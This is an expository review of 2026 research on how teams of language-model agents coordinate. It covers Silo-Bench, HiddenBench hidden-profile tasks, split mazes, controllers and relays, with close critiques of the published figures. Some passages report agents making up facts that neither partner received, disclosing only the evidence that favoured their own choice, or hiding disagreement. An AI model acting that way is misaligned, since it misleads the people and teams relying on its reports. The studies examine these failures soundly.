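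Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, tested where a team should put its strongest agents. They mixed 7-billion-parameter and weaker 1.5-billion-parameter copies of Qwen 2.5 in a modified version of the colouring task. Teams with the stronger agents at the hubs had fewer clashes than teams with them at the edge of the network, by 1.5 with 8 agents and by 10.6 with 50. The difference per agent hardly changed, from 0.19 to 0.21, so larger teams gained more mostly because they had more links. Stronger agents probably help more at the hubs because a hub that picks the wrong group can clash with more neighbours than an agent at the edge can.

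Rachmut et al. and Liu et al. used models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published a run of the full benchmark on 2026 models. Current models would probably score higher, since they can write programs that coordinate well in Hanabi and Overcooked. If AgentsNet let its agents run code, each could collect a map of the network and compute a solution, but the agents would still have to agree on which program to use.

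## Silo-Bench: computing an answer from divided data

*SILO-BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the data for a calculation among up to 100 language-model agents. Each agent holds one part, and the answer usually depends on all the parts, whereas in AgentsNet no agent holds data that the others need. Any agent can message any other, so the agents have to decide what to send and then calculate with what arrives. The amount they have to send depends on the calculation.

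### How many bits a calculation needs

The theory of this problem is called communication complexity and goes back to a 1979 paper by Andrew Yao. In the basic setting, two agents each hold half of the input and have to compute an answer that depends on both halves. Each agent can do unlimited computation on its own. The communication complexity of the task is the number of bits the agents have to exchange on the worst input when they use the best protocol.

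Some tasks need very few bits. Suppose two agents each have a list of a million zeros and ones and want to know whether the total number of ones in both lists is odd. One agent can send the parity of its own list (whether its count of ones is odd or even) as a single bit, and the other can work out the answer. But if they want to know whether their lists are identical, a protocol that is always right needs about a million bits.

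The number of bits needed can also depend on who speaks first. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a lookup task in which one agent has a manual with a yes-or-no answer for each of K error codes, and the other knows which code has come up. If only the agent with the manual can write, it has to send all K answers, at one bit each, because it doesn't know which code came up. If the other agent can write first, naming the code takes log₂ K bits and the reply takes one. With 1,024 codes, the agents need 11 bits instead of 1,024.

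### Three kinds of divided task

Communication complexity treats calculation as free, but a language model takes time to write each token of its reasoning. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, therefore count both. In their model, w agents share an input of N symbols equally. Each agent is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. At each step, an agent either writes a token for itself or sends one to other agents. They measure three things:

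- Communication is the number of messages.
- Depth is the longest chain of steps in which each step has to wait for the one before. It stands for elapsed time.
- Size is the total number of steps that all agents take.

A team can't reduce the size by more than a constant factor, because a single agent could take all the agents' turns one after another. The team may be able to reduce the depth, but not below the size divided by w.

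Reading takes almost no time in this model. A transformer can look through its whole input at once, but each of its attention heads picks out only one position. It can therefore find a single entry in a fixed number of steps, while counting takes a number of steps proportional to N. This difference leads to three kinds of task:

| Task | Messages | Depth | Effect of adding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
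| Recall | Constant | Constant | Room for longer inputs at no extra cost |
| State tracking | About w | About N/w + log₂ w | Less time but more messages |
| k-hop reasoning | About k | About k | Room for longer inputs but no time saved |

Recall means finding one entry. Suppose three agents split a list of six phone numbers, and all know that a manager agent wants Mary's number. They check their entries at the same time. The agent that has Mary's number sends it to the manager, and the others stay silent. With 300 agents and 600 phone numbers, the team would still need only one message and the same few steps.

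State tracking means following something that any symbol can change, such as the position on a chessboard after a list of moves. The simplest example is parity. Suppose four agents share the string 11100100, so that they hold 11, 10, 01 and 00:

1. Each agent works out the parity of its own two digits. The results are even, odd, odd and even.
2. The first agent sends its result to the second, and the third sends its result to the fourth. The second agent now knows that the first half of the string is odd, and the fourth knows that the second half is odd too.
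3. The second agent sends its result to the fourth, which combines odd and odd to get even. The string does contain four ones.

Ignoring constant factors, a single agent needs 1,024 steps for a string of 1,024 digits. A team of 32 needs 32 + log₂ 32 = 37 steps and sends 31 messages. A team of 1,024 needs 11 steps and sends 1,023 messages. No protocol can use far fewer messages, because any digit can change the answer, so every agent has to report.

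In k-hop reasoning, each question depends on the answer to the previous one. An example with k = 2 is "Who is the boss of George's friend?" One agent knows that George's friend is Mary, and another knows that Mary's boss is Paula. The second agent can't look up the right person until the first has announced Mary's name. Adding more agents would let the group store more facts, but it would not shorten this chain.

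Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove this for the worst case, in which the relevant facts alternate between two agents. By a known result in communication complexity, the two must then exchange a number of bits proportional to k. One token can carry about log(N + k) bits, so the proof doesn't rule out a protocol up to that factor faster.

### Why a fixed number of messages can't save time

The best kind of task for a team would be one that gets faster with more agents but needs only a fixed number of messages. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that no such task exists:

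1. Suppose a team can always solve a task with at most five messages, however long the input is and however many agents share it.
2. Give each agent just one symbol. No agent then has much to work through, and five messages add only a few steps. The team therefore finishes within a fixed number of steps, say 20, for an input of any length.
3. Now give the whole input to a single transformer. It processes all positions in parallel, so with enough layers it can do all the small agents' calculations while it reads. It then writes out the five messages one by one and updates the agents that would have received them.
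4. The single transformer therefore also finishes within a fixed number of steps, so the team has no growing delay to reduce.

These results describe what transformers can compute in principle. Trained models make mistakes, and dividing a calculation creates more places for them. If agents combine parities in pairs, and each of M combinations is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the final answer is wrong with probability

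½ × [1 − (1 − 2ε)^M].

With an error rate of 1% and one digit per agent, the answer is wrong 6.6% of the time for 8 digits, 36% for 64, and about 50% for 1,024, which is no better than chance.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from 2024, with fixed protocols. On parity, combining results in stages was more accurate than a vote among copies of the model that had each read the whole string, and the advantage grew with string length. On k-hop questions, asking for one fact at a time was also generally more accurate than voting. But voting was sometimes more accurate on questions with four hops, the smallest number tested, probably because each round of questions gave the agents another chance to err.

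### Thirty tasks for 2 to 100 agents

Silo-Bench leaves the protocol to the agents. Its 30 tasks come in three levels of ten, which differ in how much the agents need to communicate:

| Level | Examples | Efficient pattern |
|---|---|---|
| I | Largest number, majority vote, checksum | Every agent reports to one collector |
| II | Running totals, moving averages | Each agent passes a result to the next |
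| III | Sorting, matrix multiplication | Data may have to go from any agent to any other |

At Levels I and II, the necessary communication grows in proportion to the number of agents N. At Level III, it grows between N log N and N². The higher figure arises because every agent has to submit the complete answer, and an answer such as a sorted list gets longer as the team grows.

The levels don't match the three kinds of task above. Level I includes both checking whether any agent has a certain piece of text, which resembles recall, and the checksum, which consists of several parity problems side by side.

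A program generates random data and the correct answer for each run. Each agent receives about the same amount of data regardless of team size, so a team of 100 has about 50 times as much data as a team of two. The prompt describes the task but doesn't appoint a leader. It also warns the agents that none of them can solve the task alone, so they are aware that they need each other's data, unlike the agents in the next section, who fail to mention the facts that matter.

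A run lasts up to 100 rounds. The agents can communicate, wait or submit an answer, but they can't run code, so they have to do all the arithmetic themselves. An agent that submits an answer drops out and can't receive messages or correct its answer later.

Zhang and colleagues tested teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents, which communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. Each team consisted of copies of one of three open-weight models from 2025: DeepSeek-V3.1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B or Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. One run per combination gives 30 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 1,620 runs.

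### Success rate, partial score and coordination cost

The success rate S is the share of agents that submit the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues call a run successful only if S = 1, but their published percentages seem to be averages of S. For each task and way of communicating, DeepSeek's score averages six runs, one per team size. If each run counted as 0 or 1, these scores would be multiples of one-sixth, but they include 52% and 99%. The share of runs in which every agent was right may therefore be lower than the published percentages.

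The partial score gives credit for answers that are nearly right. At Level I, it counts answers within a certain distance of the correct one. At Level II, it is the share of elements that an agent computed correctly. At Level III, it is the length of the longest correctly ordered part of the answer, divided by the length of the full answer.

The relative coordination cost compares the team with the full-information baseline:

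cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate).

If the single agent, which has all the data, succeeds 80% of the time and the team succeeds 41% of the time, the cost is 1 − 41/80, or about 49%. This is the share of the single agent's success rate that is lost when the data is divided among the team.

### Results by level and team size

DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next 8.2%. The table shows DeepSeek's results:

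| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 61.7% | 36.2% |
| 5 | 72.0% | 55.3% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 17.4% | 0% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 14.3% | 0% |

The agents often found a sensible pattern of communication. When 20 DeepSeek agents looked for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to agent 0, which acted as the collector. For running totals, they wrote mostly to their neighbours but also sent many unnecessary messages to others. For sorting, almost every agent wrote to every other agent.

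The choice of model affected scores more than the communication method did. DeepSeek scored 40% with broadcasts, 39% with direct messages and 32% with shared files. GPT-OSS scored highest with direct messages, at 20%, and lowest with broadcasts, at 14%.

As DeepSeek's teams grew from 2 to 100 agents, the number of messages per sender-receiver pair fell from 2.8 to 0.14. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that agents communicate less when they need to communicate more. But an efficient team would also send fewer messages per pair as it grew. If 99 agents each send one report to a collector, and the collector sends each of them the answer, the team uses 198 messages across 9,900 pairs, or 0.02 per pair.

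Scores also varied widely within a level. At Level I, DeepSeek averaged 100% on the majority vote and 93% on the largest number, but 17% on the standard deviation and 6% on the checksum. All four tasks can use the same message pattern, so the pattern can't explain the difference. One explanation is that some tasks tolerate errors and missing data better than others. An agent that has data from 28 of 100 agents has a 28% chance of having the largest number, but it is very unlikely to get the checksum right, because any missing value or arithmetic error can change the result.

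### Longer inputs or harder coordination?

Larger teams in Silo-Bench also have more data to process, so a falling success rate doesn't by itself show that they coordinate badly. The single agent's score falls too. These are the published rates for GPT-OSS:

| Agents sharing the data | Level I: single agent | Level I: team | Level I: cost | Level III: single agent | Level III: team | Level III: cost |
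|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15.2% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 48.8% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 9.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 48.0% | 24.2% | 43.3% | 7.0% | 83.8% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 45.9% | 26.7% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 100% |

The cost measure separates the two effects, because the team's success rate equals the single agent's rate multiplied by (1 − cost). At Level I, the team's rate falls to about an eighth of its starting value between 2 and 100 agents. Over the same range, the single agent's rate falls to about a fifth of its starting value, while the team's rate as a percentage of the single agent's falls only from 85% to 50%. Most of the decline therefore comes from the longer input.

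Coordination matters more at Level III. As the number of agents rises from 2 to 20, the single agent's rate falls by a little under half, while the team's rate falls from 51% to 16% of the single agent's.

The performance losses for the largest teams are uncertain because the single-agent baseline is so low. All the single-agent rates are multiples of 1/30, so the 10% at the bottom of the table probably represents only three successes in 30 attempts. A team that scored zero could have done so by chance.

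The published figures are also inconsistent. GPT-OSS teams of two average 61.7% across the three levels in this comparison, but the average for the same teams is 34.4% in the paper's main results. The average performance loss for two agents would be about 31% with the higher figure and 61% with the lower one.

Teams could in principle have matched the single agent by sending all their raw data to a collector, which would solve the task alone and send back the answer. An agent's data averaged 312 tokens, so 100 agents held about 31,000 tokens, well within the models' 128,000-token context windows. Most of the runs therefore did not test the case that usually motivates dividing data, in which one model can't read it all.

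Zhang and colleagues argue that collectors become overwhelmed on hard tasks. They counted an agent as a leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. At Level III, runs with a leader succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 33% for runs without one. But team size may explain part of the difference. Small teams succeed more often anyway, and leaders are probably rarer in them, since a leader in a team of two would have to receive more than three-quarters of all messages. If collectors do become overwhelmed, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that agents can combine results in stages, as in the parity example, so that no agent has to read everything.

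### Did the agents have enough information?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but fail to combine it into a correct answer. They call this the "Communication-Reasoning Gap". Part of their evidence is that partial scores are higher than success rates. At Level I, DeepSeek had a partial score of 88% and a success rate of 62%. At Level III, teams of 50 or more had partial scores of 8–16% and a success rate of zero.

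However, an agent can earn a partial score without having all the data. An average calculated from a quarter of the numbers is often close to the true average. In the sorting task with a team of 50, an agent that sorts the data of four to eight agents has 8–16% of the full list in the right order. The low partial scores at Level III are therefore what one would expect from agents that lacked most of the data.

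The other evidence comes from the records of what agents did. Zhang and colleagues sorted failures into three classes, which can overlap:

| Class | What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature submission | An agent answered before it had heard from enough others | 112 | 37.2% |
| Consensus failure | Agents submitted different answers | 90 | 29.9% |
| Computation error | An agent had received all the data but answered wrongly | 86 | 28.6% |

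These percentages imply a total of 301 runs, not 1,620, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 301. Of these runs, 153 (50.8%) succeeded. That rate is well above the average for any of the three models, so the sample may not represent the whole benchmark.

The most common problem in this sample was answering too early, which occurred in up to three-quarters of the 148 failed runs. The exact share is unclear because the published overlaps imply that at least five runs with a failure label also counted as successes. In one checksum run, an agent submitted 208 after hearing from 28 of 100 agents, when the correct answer was 114. An early answer can also hurt the rest of the team, because an agent that drops out after answering can no longer reply to questions.

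Computation errors fit the diagnosis best. One agent had data from all its teammates but counted 619 numbers in a range instead of 620. However, 45 of the 86 runs with a computation error also had a premature submission. The other 41 runs make up at most 28% of the failures.

Agents can disagree because they have different data or because some of them miscalculated, so consensus failures don't settle the question. In 67 of the 90 cases, at least one agent had also answered early. In one run, 97 of 100 agents submitted the same number and two others submitted different ones.

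The rule for premature submissions counts how many agents an agent has heard from, not whether their messages were useful, so an agent that has heard from everyone may still lack the information it needs. Chu and Shen give an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the shop delivered. If each reports only the probability that the two match, both say 50% whatever they know, so the messages contain no information. If either agent names its connector, the other can tell whether the two match.

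The single-agent baseline is stronger evidence that the models struggle to integrate information. GPT-OSS solved only 20% of the Level I tasks when one agent was given all the data for 100 agents. Communication played no part in this failure, and having to coordinate lowers performance further.

An extra round to discuss strategy also helped DeepSeek teams that used direct messages. Their success rate rose only from 62.9% to 64.3% at Level I, but from 39.9% to 47.2% at Level II and from 11.5% to 17.8% at Level III. Some of the earlier failures were probably due to poor organisation, since planning doesn't make a model better at arithmetic.

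The evidence suggests that the problem was broader than a failure to integrate data. Agents often misjudged whether they had enough data, and they often miscalculated when they had enough. A more direct test would be to give an agent from a failed run the complete data and let it answer again, much as Park and colleagues reran only the final decision. If the new answer was right, missing information would be the likely cause of the failure.

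### Missing facts and misused facts in newer models

Nobody seems to have published Silo-Bench results for 2026 models, but two later studies distinguish missing information from failure to use it. One, by Chu and Shen in November 2026, used the lookup task and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. With a cap of 64 tokens, pairs that asked first answered all 100 questions correctly. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, the pair answered 74 correctly, because the entry they needed did not always fit.

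Asking first no longer helped when the agent sent the manual in a compact code. Manuals with up to 64 entries then fitted into the cap, and all 50 answers in this test were correct. A manual with 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, even though it had all the information. When Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly.

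With Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, the agent that knew the error code did not pass it on in 32 of 50 exchanges. So the same task can fail at either stage, depending on the model.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on puzzles that one agent could usually solve alone, giving each agent half of the puzzle. It covered 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The weakest models succeeded roughly half as often in pairs as alone. More capable models had smaller drops, but even the best did worse in pairs.

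In failed conversations, agents made up facts that neither of them had received, did not ask for facts they lacked, did not combine the two halves, or accepted an answer without checking it. Failure to combine the halves was the best single predictor of the loss, which supports Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis. But failure to ask was the problem most likely to occur alone, and it was especially common in failed attempts at puzzles with many constraints, such as limits on capacity.

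Sun and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt for each of the four problems, which closed a substantial part of the gap. They argue that such a simple change could not have helped so much if the models had been unable to do the reasoning.

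## HiddenBench: facts that nobody thinks to mention

The agents in Silo-Bench knew that their teammates had data they needed. In many real teams, people don't know which of their facts the others lack, so they may leave out a decisive one. HiddenBench is a benchmark of group decisions with this problem. Every agent can read every message, and an agent's private information usually fits in one sentence, so bandwidth is not the main obstacle.

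The design comes from the hidden profile, which the social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. In a hidden profile, a group must make a decision, and the facts everyone has favour a wrong option. Each member also has private facts, and the group can identify the right option only by combining them. As Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Consilience*, a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups of people talked much more about shared facts than about private ones. They were also less likely to choose correctly than groups whose members all had every fact.

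### Choosing where to evacuate

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) adapted the design for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents play village leaders who must choose one of three places to evacuate to.

| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| Everyone | A bridge over the river leads to West City |
| Everyone | A tunnel leads to East Town |
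| Everyone | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill |
| Everyone | Hotels in West City are ready with supplies |
| Everyone | East Town offers shelter and volunteers |
| Everyone | The school on North Hill is usable but lacks privacy |
| Everyone | A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
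| Agent 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

Combined, the private facts leave only the driveway to North Hill, although the shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. If the dam releases water while the river is just below the bridge, the bridge will flood. If the truck was heading to the tunnel when a fire stopped it, the tunnel is probably impassable too. Each private fact means little on its own, since a high river alone leaves the bridge open and a fire alone could be on any road.

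Each agent starts with eight facts in random order, and nothing in its prompt indicates that its teammates have different ones. Agents are instructed to write only one or two sentences per turn, but 15 turns are enough for an agent to mention all eight facts.

Shared facts are more likely to come up in conversation even if no agent prefers them. Suppose each of four agents mentions each fact it knows with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. A shared fact comes up 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% of the time, because any of the four agents can mention it. A private fact comes up 50% of the time, and all four private facts come up only 0.5⁴ = 6% of the time.

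Exchanging opinions is no substitute for sharing facts, because almost every agent favours a wrong place before the discussion. Chu and Shen tested this with a fuller version of their two-connector example. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications was right in all 60.

### People and GPT-4.1 on the same tasks

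Li and colleagues first tested people and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three hand-written tasks. They recruited 96 people online, who chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes. Each person earned $1 for choosing correctly and another $1 if the whole group did. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose correctly.

| | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
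|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The last column is the full-information baseline. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people, but only 31% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was better than people at drawing a conclusion from all the facts but worse at collecting them through conversation.

### Results for 15 models

The full benchmark has 65 tasks. Three are the hand-written ones, five come from earlier studies of people, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other 57. Li and colleagues had it generate 200 candidates, then tested GPT-4.1 agents on each before any discussion. They kept a task if the agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% when given only their own.

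This filter guarantees GPT-4.1 a high baseline on the generated tasks. Its average on the three hand-written tasks, 73.3%, was below the filter's threshold. But the filter did not use scores from after discussion, so it did not directly select tasks on which groups fail. The same tasks may be harder for other models even with all the facts, and those models' baselines ranged from 43.5% to 98.1%.

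The 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, came from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The evacuation task has three options, so choosing at random would score 33%. Before discussion, the models scored only 8% to 22% on it because the shared facts misled them.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion, compared with a baseline of 98.1% when it had all the facts. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning fell 75 points short of its baseline, and discussion did not help GPT-5 Nano. A model's baseline poorly predicted how well its groups did.

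In the transcripts, agents using the strongest models pointed out when a fact was new to them, asked for missing information and gave reasons for disagreeing. Agents using weaker models often agreed on a place before anyone had mentioned a private fact.

### More rounds, more agents and better instructions

Longer discussions did not solve the problem. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 10.8% after 5 rounds, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the margins of error are 3 to 10 points, so the final drop could be due to chance.

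Larger groups generally did worse. GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% in groups of three, 32.1% with four agents, 18.0% with five, 28.3% with six and 2.3% with seven. Each size had different tasks, and the three largest sizes had only five tasks each, so differences between tasks may explain part of the decline. But larger groups should do somewhat worse anyway when the group needs a private fact from every member. If each fact has an 80% chance of coming up, three agents mention all of theirs 51% of the time and seven agents only 21%.

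Telling GPT-4.1 agents that they had different information raised their score from 23.3% to 36.7%. Telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still well below the baseline of 73.3%. However, in the published prompt template, these instructions follow a request to write only one or two sentences, so agents told to share everything may have had to choose which instruction to follow.

Li and colleagues also instructed some agents to disagree with the rest. With one such agent in a group of four, GPT-4.1's score rose to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. Dissent can keep a group from settling too early, but it can also disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts.

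### Is the problem sharing facts or using them?

To separate the two, Li and colleagues changed how groups communicated on 18 of the tasks:

- With forced disclosure, the system adds all of an agent's facts to its first message.
- With a secretary, an extra agent summarises in each round what the others have disclosed so far.
- With "exchange, then decide", each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option may be wrong. It then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes.

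| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% | – |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | – |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |

Forced disclosure shows that both models could use the facts once they had them. GPT-4.1 groups therefore failed mainly because agents didn't mention those facts. The cause is less clear for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because adding a secretary, which can only repeat what agents have already disclosed, raised its score by 54 points. Many of its groups may have mentioned the decisive facts and then overlooked them.

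Both models scored surprisingly low in ordinary discussion on these 18 tasks. Their averages were higher on larger sets of tasks, at 32.1% for GPT-4.1 on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks and 55.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the whole benchmark. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the exchange protocol's scores are compared with these higher averages, its gains shrink from 76 points to 48 for GPT-4.1 and from 55 to 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

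The protocol may also hint at the answer. In a hidden profile, the option that looks best at first is always wrong, so an agent that has to argue against it will move away from a wrong answer even if nobody shares a new fact. Li and colleagues did not report checking for this with tasks in which the first impression is right. If agents abandoned correct answers on those tasks, the protocol would be less useful in practice than its scores suggest.

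### Controlling who speaks and about what

The exchange protocol follows the same steps in every discussion. Babu and colleagues instead developed Consilience, in which a controller decides after each message what the group needs next:

1. Each agent estimates the probability that each option is correct.
2. The controller measures how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree and how long the discussion has been. It also checks whether the last message repeated known facts or added a relevant new one, and whether the group is becoming confident without new evidence.
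3. The controller chooses one of four requests. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, disclose a new fact or contribute after saying little.
4. A challenge or a request for an explanation goes to the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's. The other requests go to the agent who has spoken least.

A further check tries the chosen request and each alternative in separate copies of the discussion. If the choice does worse than the best alternative by more than a set threshold, the system replaces it. Babu and colleagues set the threshold using past discussions, which gives a statistical guarantee of how often the controller's choices will stay within it. The guarantee applies to the controller's own measure of progress, not to whether the group's answer is correct. Running the alternatives requires many more model calls than appear in the final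 transcript.

The simplest controller, which follows fixed rules, did best. Across 12 open-weight models, its groups averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents took turns. The original problem persists in at least one newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026), which scored 43.1% when its agents took turns, 95.4% when they had all the facts and 100% with the controller.

The two sets of scores may not cover the same tasks. Consilience's published scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the scores for taking turns are consistent with 65 tasks run three times each. A difference in tasks is unlikely to explain a 57-point gap, but it matters more for the paper's finding that Consilience beat the full-information baseline by an average of 13 points.

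That baseline is also weak, because the agents with all the facts voted without discussion. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 26.7% with all the facts and 64.4% with the rule-based controller. It probably benefited from working through the problem in stages. On a second set of tasks, about travel planning, even agents that simply took turns scored 49.8%, while agents with all the facts scored 36.6%.

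Babu and colleagues removed one type of request at a time and found that the score fell most without the request directed at quiet agents. Removing the request for new facts also lowered the score, while removing challenges had only a modest effect. The controller's gains therefore seem to come mainly from drawing out private facts rather than from casting doubt on the leading option.

### Sharing only the evidence for one's own answer

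Agents that know which of their facts are private may still choose the wrong ones to share. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They told the agents in the prompt that each had private information. In each of three rounds, an agent stated its preferred answer and could disclose one private fact. Discussion improved HiddenBench scores substantially under these conditions. They are easier than the original conditions because an agent knows what its teammates lack.

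The researchers also designed a task in which five agents choose between two job candidates, the better one being the candidate with more positive findings. All the agents see three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest version, each agent also has one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. Each agent therefore sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, and prefers the weaker one. If the agents disclose everything, they have 11 findings for the stronger candidate and 8 for the weaker.

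Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to disclose the findings that supported their current choice. GPT-4o mini, an older model without this ability, disclosed more of the evidence the group needed. It used that evidence less well but still gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did.

Mansuri and colleagues also asked agents for their answers in private, to see how often they concealed a disagreement. In their mathematical model, an agent that disagrees with the majority conceals this with probability c, and then adopts the majority's answer with probability a. Openly stated disagreement corrects wrong answers at a net rate γ. A correct minority can grow only if c is below

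c* = γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, for example, the limit is 55%. The further a group was above its limit, the less it usually gained from discussion, a pattern that was clear on HiddenBench. Forcing agents to always state the majority's answer almost eliminated the gain. But when four models had to state their own answers, only GPT-4o mini improved. The other three already gave the same answers in public as in private, so concealed disagreement could not have held them back.

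Groups of people can also share more information without making better decisions. This happened in a study, cited in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), in which a language model moderated the groups' discussions.

### Half a maze each

Even agents that know what they are missing can fail to explain what they see. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same 6 × 6 maze but replaced about half the cells on each agent's map with question marks. Together, the two maps showed the whole maze. The prompt told the agents that they would have to share information. They could write in any format but had to agree on every move.

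The researchers compared three conditions for 32 models, most of them from 2025. In the first, a single agent saw the whole maze, and about half the models scored almost perfectly. In the second, a single agent received both half-maps, and about a third of the models did significantly worse. In the third, two copies of a model each received one half-map, and nearly all the models did worse than they had alone.

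A team's progress score is (a − b) / a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go when the team stops or makes an invalid move. A team that stops two steps from the end of an eight-step route scores 0.75. The table shows results for pairs of identical models.

| Model | Average progress | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
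| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Lost information explains only part of the drop from working alone to working in pairs. A single agent planned a whole route and could check it, while pairs had to agree on one move at a time. Some Claude Sonnet 4 pairs also split up to explore separately, which the grading program could not score properly. In larger environments, planning can also fail when agents have plenty of information. In *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026), teams of o4-mini with a full map and an open chat scored 90 points in a building with 5 rooms and 20 points in one with 100 rooms.

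The transcripts show many communication failures. In one, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row and column, but its partner read them as column and row. Neither agent noticed, because the start and goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which mean the same either way. GPT-4.1 mini agents often didn't describe their maps at all and asked only about the next cell. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead had an average progress score of 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the others. Part of this difference arises because stronger models plan ahead more often.

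The first message had a large effect on the score. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In its opening messages, o3 typically explained its coordinates, listed every cell it could see and asked about the rest. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote first, o3 tended to copy its partner's vague, step-by-step style.

Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini took its place. This substantially improved the weaker model's results, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and could not have given away the route. The later o3 was brought into a conversation between the two weaker agents, the less it helped.

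## Work handed on through short summaries

The agents in HiddenBench and the maze task could ask each other questions, but in many language-model systems work moves in only one direction. Each worker finishes its subtask, writes a summary, called a relay, for the next worker, and stops. The next worker sees only the relay and its own subtask, so a missing fact can cause errors in all the later work. But a short relay can help, because the next worker doesn't have to read a long record full of irrelevant detail. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, proposed a formula for when the benefit outweighs the loss and tested it on five benchmarks.

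### Why an unlimited relay makes no difference

In Yu and colleagues' model, a planner splits a task into subtasks. Each worker starts with its subtask, a first observation and a relay, which is the previous worker's summary. The worker records everything it thinks, does and observes in a context M, then condenses M into its own relay m. A single agent, by contrast, keeps one context for the whole task.

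If relays can be as long as necessary, a team can reproduce any single agent:

1. Cut the single agent's run into stretches, one for each worker.
2. Give the first worker the whole task and the single agent's rules for thinking and acting. It will reach the end of its stretch with the same context as the single agent.
3. Let it send that entire context as its relay. The second worker then starts exactly where the single agent would have been.
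4. Repeat this for each worker. The last one gives the single agent's answer.

A team that divides the work in the same way can therefore differ from the single agent only because its agents leave something out when they pass work on. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) explains that when all the workers are copies of one model, a single agent can also play their roles in turn within one conversation. The number of agents then matters less than how much each one has to read.

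### The gain from a relay

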